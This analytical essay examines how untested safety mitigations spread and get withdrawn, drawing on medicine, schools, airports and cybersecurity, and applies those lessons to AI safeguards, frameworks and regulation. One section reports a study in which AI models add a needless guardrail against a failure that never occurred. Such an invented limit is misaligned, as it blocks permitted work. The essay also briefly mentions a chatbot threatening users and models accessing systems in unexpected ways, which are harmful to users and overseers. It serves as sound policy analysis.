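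The defence fails if the hospital later cites the same glance as a reason to let the program choose drug doses. It also fails for companion chatbots, because nobody has shown that parents fear them more than they should. A reminder that reassures parents without protecting their children could lead parents to supervise less and legislators to see less need for a measure that works.

### Harm measures to record in any trial

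A trial should record each kind of harm, as well as the benefit, in both groups. The table gives examples for the two measures discussed above.

| Kind of harm | Reminders on a companion chatbot | Human review of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injury | Distress and talk of self-harm soon after a reminder | Correct decisions that reviewers overturned |
| Blocked legitimate use | People who leave in the middle of a conversation about a crisis | Valid applications refused or delayed |
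| Risk moved elsewhere | Use of other chatbots that have no reminders | Errors in cases that staff sent around the review |
| Relaxed precautions | Parents who stop using other controls | Tests of the system that the agency drops once review begins |

The trial also needs a count of serious harm from every cause. Counting only deaths from irregular heartbeats would have missed 10 of the 37 extra deaths in CAST. For a chatbot, this means counting all serious harm to users during the trial, including harm that seems unrelated to the mitigation.

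A trial should report separate results for some groups, and those groups should be chosen before it starts. An average over all users could hide harm to the isolated people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about, so a trial of reminders should measure loneliness at the start and recruit enough lonely users to analyze separately.

If a trial finds no serious harm, its report should give the highest rate of harm that the result can't rule out. If none of the 5,000 users who got the mitigation were seriously injured, that rate is 6 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which would mean 6,000 injuries among ten million users.

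People with no stake in the mitigation should see the data on harm while the trial is running. In CAST, a board independent of the investigators and the manufacturers reviewed the deaths so far in April 1989, and the trial stopped both drugs that month.

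## How untested mitigations become standard

Doctors widely prescribed certain heart drugs before CAST, a large trial, tested whether they saved lives. Security controls also often spread before there is evidence that they work, and AI mitigations have begun to do the same. An organisation can have good reasons for adopting a measure that are unrelated to whether it works.

### Six routes to adoption

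In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become alike because they give in to pressure from governments and others they depend on, copy each other when they are unsure what to do, and hire professionals who have learned the same norms. DiMaggio and Powell expected this to happen even without evidence that the shared practices made the organisations more efficient.

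Online banking provides an example. In 2005 US regulators told banks that a password alone was not enough for high-risk transactions, but left them to choose what to add. Bank of America had customers pick a picture that the real site would show at every login and a fake site could not. ING Direct and Vanguard used similar pictures. In a 2007 laboratory study, *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Stuart Schechter and colleagues removed the picture while people logged in to their own accounts, and 23 of 25 entered their passwords anyway. People may take less care in a laboratory than at home, but the result gave little reason to think that customers would notice a missing picture.

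Copying a measure saves money if the first adopter tested it. But if every bank assumes that the others had good reasons for adopting it, ten banks using the measure are no better evidence that it works than one bank using it.

**Standards and audits.** An auditor can quickly check whether a company has a control, and two auditors will usually agree. Checking whether the control works takes longer and leaves more room for argument. In September 2013 the US retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard. By mid-December thieves had taken the details of about 40 million cards. Target had installed a system to detect malicious software, and it raised alerts, but staff did not act on them in time. Confirming that the system was installed would not have revealed this problem, but planting a harmless test file and timing the response might have. One theft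 doesn't show that the standard is useless, since nobody knows how many others it prevented.

**Insurance.** Insurers often ask about particular controls before they offer cover. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the firm had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Insurers have more reason than most to care whether a control works, because they pay when it fails, but they can learn from an application form only whether the customer claims to have it.

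**Liability.** A 2018 Ohio law lets a company sued over a data breach defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The company doesn't have to show that the framework reduces breaches, so dropping a listed control because its own tests found no benefit may weaken its defence. But courts don't always accept common practice. In 2012 a US appeals court found a Maine bank's security commercially unreasonable, partly because the bank had started asking security questions on almost every transaction, which gave keystroke-recording software more chances to capture the answers.

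**Vendors.** Companies that sell a mitigation usually know it best, but a bad result in a trial with a control group could force them to withdraw it. Sectigo sold the certificates behind the badge that Google removed from Chrome. It defended the badge with figures that could not show whether the badge protected anyone.

In March 2013 the US Transportation Security Administration announced that it would let air passengers carry small knives again. Its head, John Pistole, argued that such knives could not bring down an aircraft with a locked cockpit door, and that searching for them distracted staff from looking for bombs. Flight attendants, several airlines and members of Congress objected, and the agency abandoned the plan in June. The attendants had a point, since a knife can still injure people in the cabin. But an official has little to gain from lifting even a useless ban, because people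 will blame the official if a stabbing follows, whether or not the ban would have prevented it.

A control that enters a standard because many companies use it may then appear on insurers' forms and in legal defences. A later adopter may count the standard, the forms and the defences as three independent endorsements, when all of them rest on the same untested practice.

### Long lists of AI mitigations and little measurement

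*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 and risk management for 125. Only 101 were technical or security measures, including nine for aligning models with human values.

The researchers recorded which mitigations people had proposed, but did not assess their effectiveness, cost or interactions. Many entries don't name a risk. By the paper's counts, 71 came from documents that linked no mitigation to a risk, and another 221 from documents that left the link implicit. A mitigation with no stated risk fails the first question in the form for a testable claim. The category names are also vague. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), warned that an organisation could do almost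 anything that identifies or reduces AI risks and call it "risk management".

One of the 13 documents, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to addressing what works. It reports a survey of 76 experts on whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, compared with 62–87% for outside audits before release and 51–84% for filtering requests and answers. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible.

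These figures are opinions about effects, useful for deciding what to test first, especially as the experts also gave their reasons. But the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Those assumptions exclude many of the ways mitigations fail, such as a filter being switched off for eleven months. The sample also included few people from companies that would have to run the measures, since only 7.9% worked in industry.

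The survey and the catalogue share sources, so they are not independent endorsements of the same measures. Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from a 2023 British government paper, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The MIT catalogue includes 170 mitigations from that paper and 28 from the survey. When choosing measures, Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence of effectiveness in related fields, but also for expert recommendations and practices that some companies had already adopted. A measure can therefore appear in several lists because one list copied it from another.

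The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of researchers prepares for governments, calls the overall effectiveness of current safeguards uncertain (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). It attributes this partly to a lack of shared ways to measure how safeguards perform in real use. It also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

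The full *International AI Safety Report 2026* followed in February. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report found that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* adds that pre-release tests do not always predict how a system behaves in real use.

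### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

At least twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to test their most capable models and what protections they will add as the dangers grow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

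No framework set a clear, measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None proved that the company's safeguards would meet its own goals for them. No company scored above 25% on that criterion, and the six that reached 25% mostly did so by describing tests or promising to run some. Only OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, described any outside check of whether their misuse safeguards were sufficient, and both made it optional.

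Imitation can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both left room to judge their safeguards against their competitors'. Under its policy, Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. This may be true for any one company, but if all of them reason this way, safeguards could weaken across the industry without anyone measuring the effect. The review covered Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

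The review covers only the frameworks, so it doesn't count evidence published elsewhere, such as Anthropic's tests of its classifiers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it scores companies on whether they have made commitments, regardless of how good those commitments are. A company could raise its score by promising an audit and then hire an auditor who lacked the skill to find anything. A company that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this could make AI substantially safer, but that depends on whether better frameworks reduce risk, which the review could not test. SaferAI, the organisation behind the review, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

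### What the new rules require

Governments have started to turn these practices into rules. Whether a rule leads to better evidence depends on what a company has to show.

| Rule | What a company has to show | Presence or effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A safety framework, and tests of how well its mitigations work | Both, but with no set pass mark |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, and that the company follows it | Presence |
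| White House accord | A safety team, an auditor, internal standards and board review | Presence in every dated commitment |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also requires signatories to test how well their mitigations work, including against people trying to get round them. This testing requirement comes closest to requiring proof that mitigations work, but the developer chooses much of the method, and resisting attack in a test is still a surrogate for preventing harm. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge whether the code and similar rules from that year would achieve their aims.

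California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. According to Stelling and colleagues, it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The fines may make companies more likely to do what they have promised, but they also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a broken vague promise is harder to prove. A company complies with New York's law on chatbot reminders by showing the reminder, regardless of how the reminder affects users.

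In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House accord, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on deadlines (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

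A company could meet all of these dates by producing a list of staff, a signed contract, two documents and the minutes of a meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord does call for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. (This is Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, not the Desai who studied benchmarks.) But it doesn't define who is qualified to do this, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and get a favourable report. This gap is real, though Schellman sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

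The White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could measure the controls' effect by setting up decoy systems that a model has no permission to enter, then counting how often models get in and how often the company notices, with the controls on and off. Some commercial audits are moving in this direction. Desai describes a new joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the certification company AIUC, which combines a conventional audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

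### A guardrail against a failure that never happened

AI systems can also add unnecessary safeguards. An AI agent runs inside ordinary software that includes its instructions, filters and guardrails. Some developers now let another model improve that software by reading records of what went wrong, proposing changes, and keeping those that reduce the number of failures.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested what such a model does when nothing has gone wrong. (This is not the Wang team that studied tests for agents.) They gave five models records of a simple board game in which every move was marked as legal. Each model could add any of four components, including a guardrail against breaking a "special rule". None of the moves could break such a rule, so the right answer was to add nothing.

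When the records had no noticeable pattern, the models never added the guardrail in 60 runs. The researchers then used records in which some games happened to include repeat visits to the same square. These visits were also legal, but the models added the guardrail in 15 of 60 runs, explaining that the repeated moves probably broke a special rule. They seem to have taken this idea from chess, where repetition does matter. Three other patterns that resemble no familiar rule never triggered the guardrail in 180 runs. The models could recognise a case that needed the guardrail, since they added it in all 60 runs where the records contained a real violation.

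One model, GLM-5.1, produced 11 of the 15 mistakes, and two models made none, so the 25% rate can't be applied to AI tools in general. The causes of the mistakes are more informative than the rate. The original instructions told the models they were looking at failing games. Neutral wording eliminated the mistake, and so did adding a sentence that said the list of rules was complete. A manager who asks a safety team how it will respond to a threat, without first asking whether the threat has ever occurred, may be giving it the same kind of instruction.

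In a further experiment the models proposed changes over four rounds, and the system's acceptance rule determined what happened to the guardrail:

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with the needless guardrail after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Accept it if the score gets no worse | 11 of 60 |
| Accept it only if the score improves | 2 of 60 |
| Accept it only if it stops a confirmed failure | 0 of 60 |

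In the two runs in the middle row, the guardrail was bundled with useful fixes. The bundle improved the score, so the system accepted all of it. The same can happen when a company launches three safeguards together, sees fewer incidents and credits all three. The strictest rule kept the needless guardrail out and still let in the useful fixes in all 60 runs where the records contained real failures.

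No run removed the guardrail, because the researchers had built a system that could only add measures, to see how needless ones build up under that rule. If a guardrail has a chance *q* of being added each round and can never be removed, the chance that it is present after *k* rounds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. The measured *q* was 5%, which gives 19% after four rounds, close to the 11 in 60 (18%) observed. It would give 64% after 20 rounds if *q* were the same for every model, but it differed between these models.

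When Wang and colleagues had the models take a second look, the models removed the guardrail 88% of the time. They also removed it when given an accurate record of what each component had contributed, but when the record was wrong, they removed useful components just as readily. A company that reviews its safeguards therefore needs trustworthy measurements of each one, or it may drop the wrong ones. The list of measures grew in this case because the procedure had no step for removing one, whereas Herley blamed the growth of security advice on claims that nobody can refute.

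### Warning signs an observer can check

An outsider can look for most of these signs in public documents or by asking a few questions.

| Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The main reason for the measure is that others use it | Follow the citations back until they reach a measurement or run out |
| Nobody can name a failure that it would have stopped | Ask for one confirmed incident or, if the harm has never happened, one successful attack on an unprotected copy of the model |
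| The audit would have had the same result if the measure did nothing | See whether the auditor tested the measure or only looked at policies, contracts and settings |
| The people vouching for it designed it or sell it | Look for commercial ties, and find out who set the scope of the audit |
| It arrived in a package with other measures | Ask whether anyone has tested the system without it |
| The company can weaken it if competitors do | Search the safety framework for comparisons with other developers |
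| Measures only accumulate | Count those added and removed in the past two years, and ask who can approve a removal |

A measure can show several of these signs and still work. Standards, insurers and vendors all promote multi-factor authentication, and many companies adopted it because others had. But Google reported in 2019 that sending a code to the account owner's phone blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. The signs are a reason to ask for figures like these.

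## What led earlier fields to withdraw measures that did not work

Organisations sometimes withdraw a measure that doesn't work, but often only years after good evidence against it appears. Medicine, schools, airports and computer security have examples of both quick and slow correction. Comparing them gives some idea of what is needed besides evidence.

### The American review of older drugs

From 1938, US manufacturers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but usually not that it worked. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency intervened. The FDA sometimes demanded proof of benefit for drugs against deadly diseases such as cancer, because it considered a worthless drug unsafe if it took the place of a proven one.

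The law changed in 1962 because of a disaster involving a drug's safety, not its effectiveness. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, at first mainly about drug prices. In 1961 health officials abroad linked thalidomide, a sedative that some women took for morning sickness, to severe birth defects. FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it, but its American distributor had already supplied it to nearly 20,000 patients. Congress then passed a law that left out Kefauver's price controls but required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective. Manufacturers also had to wait for FDA's approval, however long it took.

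The law also applied to drugs already on sale. In 1966 FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence for them. Thirty panels of six experts spent three years on about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, and found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. FDA took much longer to act on these findings, partly because companies went to court. By 1984 it had completed 98% of the work and judged about a third of the drugs ineffective.

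These figures count verdicts, and FDA doesn't seem to have published a total for drugs withdrawn. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, quotes a letter to Congress in which FDA said that about 2,225 of the 3,400 drugs had at least one effective use, which leaves about 1,175 with none. FDA also estimated that each drug in the review had five close copies on the market, so the verdicts against those 1,175 may have affected some 7,000 products.

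A few cases lasted decades. A manufacturer can ask for a hearing before FDA withdraws its approval, and the drug may stay on sale until the case ends. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists an April 2022 final decision in a case with a 1975 file number, and six other cases that are still open. In 2016 about 200 unapproved products were on sale while cases like these were open. Under the 1962 law, delay keeps a new drug off the market, but makers of old drugs could keep selling them during a delay and so had little reason to hurry.

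### Established treatments that failed in trials

The 1962 law didn't cover surgery. It also didn't cover a doctor's decision to prescribe an approved drug for a different condition, which is how the heart drugs in the CAST trial came into wide use. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for established practices of every kind that had failed a randomized trial. It called a result a reversal if the practice did no better than an older or lesser form of care.

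A review of 3,017 trials found that 1,644 tested practices already in use, and 396 of those (24%) were reversals, meaning the practice proved no better than an older or lesser treatment. For example, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings got clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. But 5% of the patients with stockings had side effects, compared with 1% of those without.

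The 24% may overstate the share of all medical practices that don't work, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question, confirmed only 53% of the reversals. Most of the rest had an inconclusive review or none. Reversals were less common in cancer journals, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* found 64 among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

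Industry was the only funder of 9% of the trials behind these reversals, and 64% had no industry funding. That is what we would expect if companies avoid testing products that already sell well, but Herrera-Perez and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for trials that supported a practice. Their list also doesn't show how many doctors stopped using a treatment after it failed.

### Drug education in American schools

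In Drug Abuse Resistance Education (DARE), police officers visit schools to teach children to refuse drugs. The Los Angeles police and school district started it in 1983, and within about a decade most American school districts were using it. A 1989 law helped by reserving part of each state's federal drug-education funds for programmes of this type and naming DARE as an example.

The first randomized trials appeared in 1991. In North Carolina, Christopher Ringwalt and colleagues found that DARE improved children's attitudes but had no detectable effect on their use of alcohol or tobacco. Susan Ennett and colleagues combined eight studies in 1994 and found an average effect on drug use of 0.06 standard deviations, which is close to zero. In 1999 Donald Lynam and colleagues followed up 1,002 young people in Kentucky ten years after their school had given them either DARE or ordinary drug education,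 and found that the DARE group was no less likely to use drugs.

DARE's defenders replied that these studies had tested an old version of the lessons. This was partly true, because DARE had revised its curriculum in the meantime, but any ten-year follow-up tests lessons that are ten years old. They also argued that DARE built trust between children and the police, which a trial of its effect on drug use doesn't measure. Building trust may be a reason to send police officers into schools, but it isn't evidence that DARE prevents drug use.

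A change in funding rules seems to have put the decisive pressure on DARE. From 1998 the US Department of Education required districts that took its drug-prevention grants to choose programmes backed by research evidence, and DARE was not on the list recommended by the department's experts. In February 2001 DARE's leaders announced a new curriculum, which researchers at the University of Akron would develop and test with $13.7 million from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity.

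That replacement was tested in a large randomized trial, which the original had not been before it spread. In 2009 Zili Sloboda and colleagues reported that pupils who had taken the new lessons drank and smoked more than the control group. DARE then switched to another curriculum, "keepin' it REAL". The main evidence for it was a trial with seventh-graders in Phoenix, but DARE later introduced a version for younger children. The grant rule had got DARE to change its lessons within three years, which seven years of disappointing studies had failed to do, but it didn't ensure that the next lessons worked.

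### Behaviour detection at airports

In 2006 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began having officers watch airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, such as how people swallowed or how wide their eyes were. Passengers who showed enough signs got a pat-down and a search, and officers could call the police.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2010 that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had launched its behaviour-detection programme without validating the science behind it. By the time GAO published *Aviation Security* (2013), TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme. GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. Officers at different airports also referred passengers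 at very different rates, and 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said some of the behavioural signs were subjective.

TSA did have a study in its favour. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, reported that officers using the signs found more high-risk passengers, such as people with forged documents, than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. Airports also joined the study at different times of year, when different kinds of people were travelling. Finally, the study measured a surrogate outcome, because someone with a forged document isn't necessarily a threat to an aircraft.

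GAO recommended that TSA limit spending on the programme until it had valid evidence. The department refused, partly because it disagreed with the analysis. In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence, and TSA sent a report that August. TSA also cut its list of signs from more than 90 to 36 and later cited 178 sources for them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these sources were items like news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 supported any of the signs TSA had cited them for, and 28 of the 36 signs had no valid support.

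TSA ended the stand-alone programme in November 2017. It moved about 2,660 screeners and $196 million to ordinary checkpoints, where passenger numbers were rising. A 2016 law had already required the agency to use these officers for regular screening. TSA officials called the auditors' recommendation "one of several factors", so the need for staff may have mattered as much as the lack of evidence. The screeners' union, AFGE, had opposed the cut because the officers also watched the public area in front of the checkpoints, and gunmen and bombers had attacked such areas at other airports. This is a good argument for stationing officers there, but it doesn't show that the list of signs helps them.

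TSA kept using behaviour detection after it closed the programme. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), the agency had trained 2,541 screeners at 117 airports in the revised method by January 2019, almost as many as it had moved to checkpoints. They used it mainly alongside dog teams. TSA updated its checklists for supervising behaviour detection in October 2019, and there seems to be no public record that it has stopped the practice since.

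A related programme, Quiet Skies, ended in June 2025. Undercover air marshals had watched selected passengers for behaviour such as sweating or frequent trips to the bathroom, according to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said the programme cost $200 million a year, had never stopped a terrorist, and had served political ends (The Washington Times, 2025). Terrorists on aircraft are so rare that even a good programme might never stop one, so that record is weak evidence that Quiet Skies was useless. TSA could have tested it in other ways. In 2017 GAO found that the agency had data on the effectiveness of its checkpoints and explosives dogs, but none for behaviour detection or the air marshals.

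### Which computer security controls work

No public body evaluates security controls the way the FDA evaluates drugs. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, found no authority that collects the evidence and ranks controls by how well they work, so they tried to do this themselves, using 18 studies that compared real organisations' controls with real incidents. Eleven of the studies came from industry and seven from universities.

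Reducing the number of systems attackers can reach, for example by closing unused network connections and switching off unneeded features, ranked first. Installing security updates promptly ranked second. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, firms that didn't reduce their exposure in this first way were 5.58 times as likely to make an insurance claim as firms that did. The next best control had a ratio of 2.92. Multi-factor authentication had the lowest ratio of the eleven controls, at 1.44, although a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may apply it to only some accounts, or that large firms may face attackers skilled enough to get round it. They conclude that how an organisation runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, and that requiring specific controls by law is unlikely to reduce risk.

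Insurers' data help because a claim represents an actual loss, whereas many academic studies count infected machines, which may never cost the owner anything. Insurers also know about customers who had no incident, and a broker like Marsh can pool claims from many insurers. Most insurers and brokers don't sell the controls they are comparing, whereas Microsoft and Google do, and a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product fails.

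Insurers didn't randomly assign the controls, however, so a control can look effective because careful firms are more likely to have it. Suppose half of all firms are well run and 1% of them make a claim each year, compared with 3% of the others. If 80% of the well-run firms have a certain control and only 20% of the others do, then

claim rate with the control = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

claim rate without it = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.6%

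Firms without the control are 1.86 times as likely to make a claim as firms with it, even though the control does nothing. That ratio is higher than Marsh's for multi-factor authentication and for staff training (1.76). Another study seems to have the same problem. In it, firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware attacks, and firms without it paid in 81%. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore files, so the firms that had it were probably better prepared in other ways.

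Confounding is a less likely explanation for the largest ratio, 5.58. It is possible, but a hidden difference between the firms, such as how well they are managed, would have to make a claim at least 5.58 times as likely to produce that ratio by itself. Confounding can also hide a benefit. Banks have strong controls but still suffer many attacks because criminals prefer to target them.

Woods and Seymour also warn that researchers study what they can measure. A scan from outside can detect an exposed or outdated server but not whether anyone reads the security logs, which may partly explain why exposed systems and updates ranked highest. Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research used different evidence in *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*. It rejected sources that didn't publish their methods, which left three. Its twelve best-supported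 controls include three kinds of multi-factor authentication but not prompt updates. A company that wanted to drop its least useful control would get different advice from the two lists, and nobody is responsible for resolving the disagreement.

### Comparing the cases

The table adds three cases from earlier sections. In the last row, researchers gave up the practice of testing defences only against fixed attacks.

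| Measure | Adopted | First contrary evidence | Withdrawn | Who could remove it | What tipped the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved without proof of benefit | 1938–62 | Expert panels, 1966–69 | Most verdicts by 1984, six cases still open | FDA | A law requiring proof, passed after thalidomide |
| DARE's original lessons | 1983 | Trials from 1991 | Redesign announced in 2001, new lessons again from 2009 | DARE and school districts | Federal grant rules |
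| Airport behaviour detection | 2006 | GAO's 2010 report | Separate programme in 2017, technique still in use in 2019 | TSA and Congress | Pressure on its budget and a need for checkpoint staff |
| Password expiry | 1985 | Survey in 1999, cracking study in 2010 | US advice in 2017, federal ban in 2025 | NIST for federal agencies, other organisations for themselves | Stolen passwords that showed what users did, and a fresh rewrite |
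| Browser badge | 2007 | Laboratory study in 2007 | 2019 | Browser makers | Google's trial |
| Fixed-attack tests of image classifiers | Mid-2010s | Broken defences, 2017–18 | Mostly by 2020, but common again for language models | Researchers and reviewers | Repeated public failures |

**Outcome data.** There was evidence against each measure before it was withdrawn, but only the badge was withdrawn within a year of the decisive test. DARE kept its lessons for a decade after the first trials. Some measures were also withdrawn without data on the harm they were meant to prevent. Nobody had counted break-ins with and without password expiry, and TSA never had data on whether behaviour detection made flights safer. Good data seem to help mainly by giving someone with authority a reason to act.

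Every measure had a body with the power to withdraw it, but some were withdrawn faster than others, perhaps because those bodies had different interests. The TSA could have ended behaviour detection at any time, but it would have had to admit that it had wasted $900 million. Google lost very little by hiding the badge, because other companies sold the certificates. The FDA didn't make the drugs it reviewed, and the law required it to review all of them, whether or not anyone had complained.

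Having a replacement made withdrawal easier in some cases. NIST could recommend longer passwords and checks for stolen ones, and DARE could keep its officers in classrooms with new lessons. But Google withdrew the badge without replacing it, and for behaviour detection, having other work for the officers may have been enough. A replacement can also be worse than the original, as DARE found, so it needs its own test.

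In three cases, change came shortly after a measure's funder or regulator demanded proof that it worked. The result depended on who judged the proof. The FDA used outside experts and could take a drug off the market. The Department of Education had a list of programmes with evidence behind them, and DARE wasn't on it. Congress asked the TSA only for a report, which the TSA could write itself.

A combination of causes probably explains these cases best. Withdrawal was most likely when someone who didn't depend on the measure could judge the evidence and make the measure's owner face consequences if it failed. Because the table has only six cases and the four possible causes often occur together, it can't show whether this combination is necessary or how much each part contributes.

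The choice of cases also limits what the table can show. It can't include useless measures that nobody has tested, which may be the most common kind. It also leaves out useful measures that were withdrawn by mistake, which would show the harm in making withdrawal easier. Most of the cases are American and well known because critics wrote about them, so public criticism may matter less than the table suggests. The dates also involve judgement, since password expiry took seven years to be dropped if we count from the cracking study and 18 if we count from the earlier survey.

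### What AI deployment has and lacks

AI companies are better placed than a school district to find out whether a measure works. They can run removal trials like Google's, and they can withdraw a filter for every user in a day. Outside researchers have good reason to attack published defences because breaking one can earn them a reputation, and the companies themselves employ some of the best people who do this work.

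But in most cases the company that runs a mitigation also decides whether the evidence for it is good enough, as TSA did. The company may have told customers and governments that the mitigation makes its model safe to release, so a bad result would hurt it more than one about the badge hurt Google. No public body is required to review existing AI mitigations one by one, as FDA's panels did with drugs. Where the law prescribes a mitigation, as with New York's chatbot reminders, even a company with strong evidence against it has to wait for the legislature to change the law before dropping it.

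Large customers and government buyers could make the kind of demand that led DARE to change. They would need to specify for themselves what evidence is acceptable and have someone independent assess it, or they may receive something like the 178 sources TSA provided. Insurers could help with harms common enough to produce many claims, such as agents deleting files or leaking data. They would need to know which mitigations were running at the time of each incident, and to compare customers who are similar apart from their mitigations.

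DARE defended its programme by saying that the studies had tested an old version. AI companies will almost always be able to say the same, because they replace their models every few months. They will sometimes be right, since a mitigation that failed with one model may work with the next. A buyer can address this by requiring the company to repeat the same test, with and without the mitigation, on every new version before release.

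## Deciding whether to adopt, adopt provisionally or withdraw

People usually have to decide about a mitigation before anyone has finished testing it. Adopting it on weak evidence may make an ineffective practice standard, as happened with some password rules, but waiting leaves users exposed to the harm it is meant to prevent. Researchers disagree about which mistake is worse.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

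*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can stop that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to publish. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a disaster that hasn't happened yet leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Nine successes can't rule out a failure rate of 28%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

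Tobacco and fossil fuel companies have also used calls for more research to put off regulation. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. People who hold this view worry that acting too early produces useless measures. They also want policy to help produce evidence, for instance through pre-release testing, later reports of harm and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had business ties that the article didn't disclose. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

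A government can act on incomplete evidence about a risk and still ask whether the measure it has chosen reduces that risk. Tobacco companies demanded more proof of the risk itself, that smoking was harmful. For years almost nobody demanded proof that measures such as password expiry and the DARE lessons did any good.

Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems. But they see limited understanding as a reason to adopt rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and let outsiders assess risks, because those rules produce information. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025 fully required independent risk assessments. They respond to the objection that such rules are a burden by saying that the leading developers have already promised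 to do much of what the rules would require.

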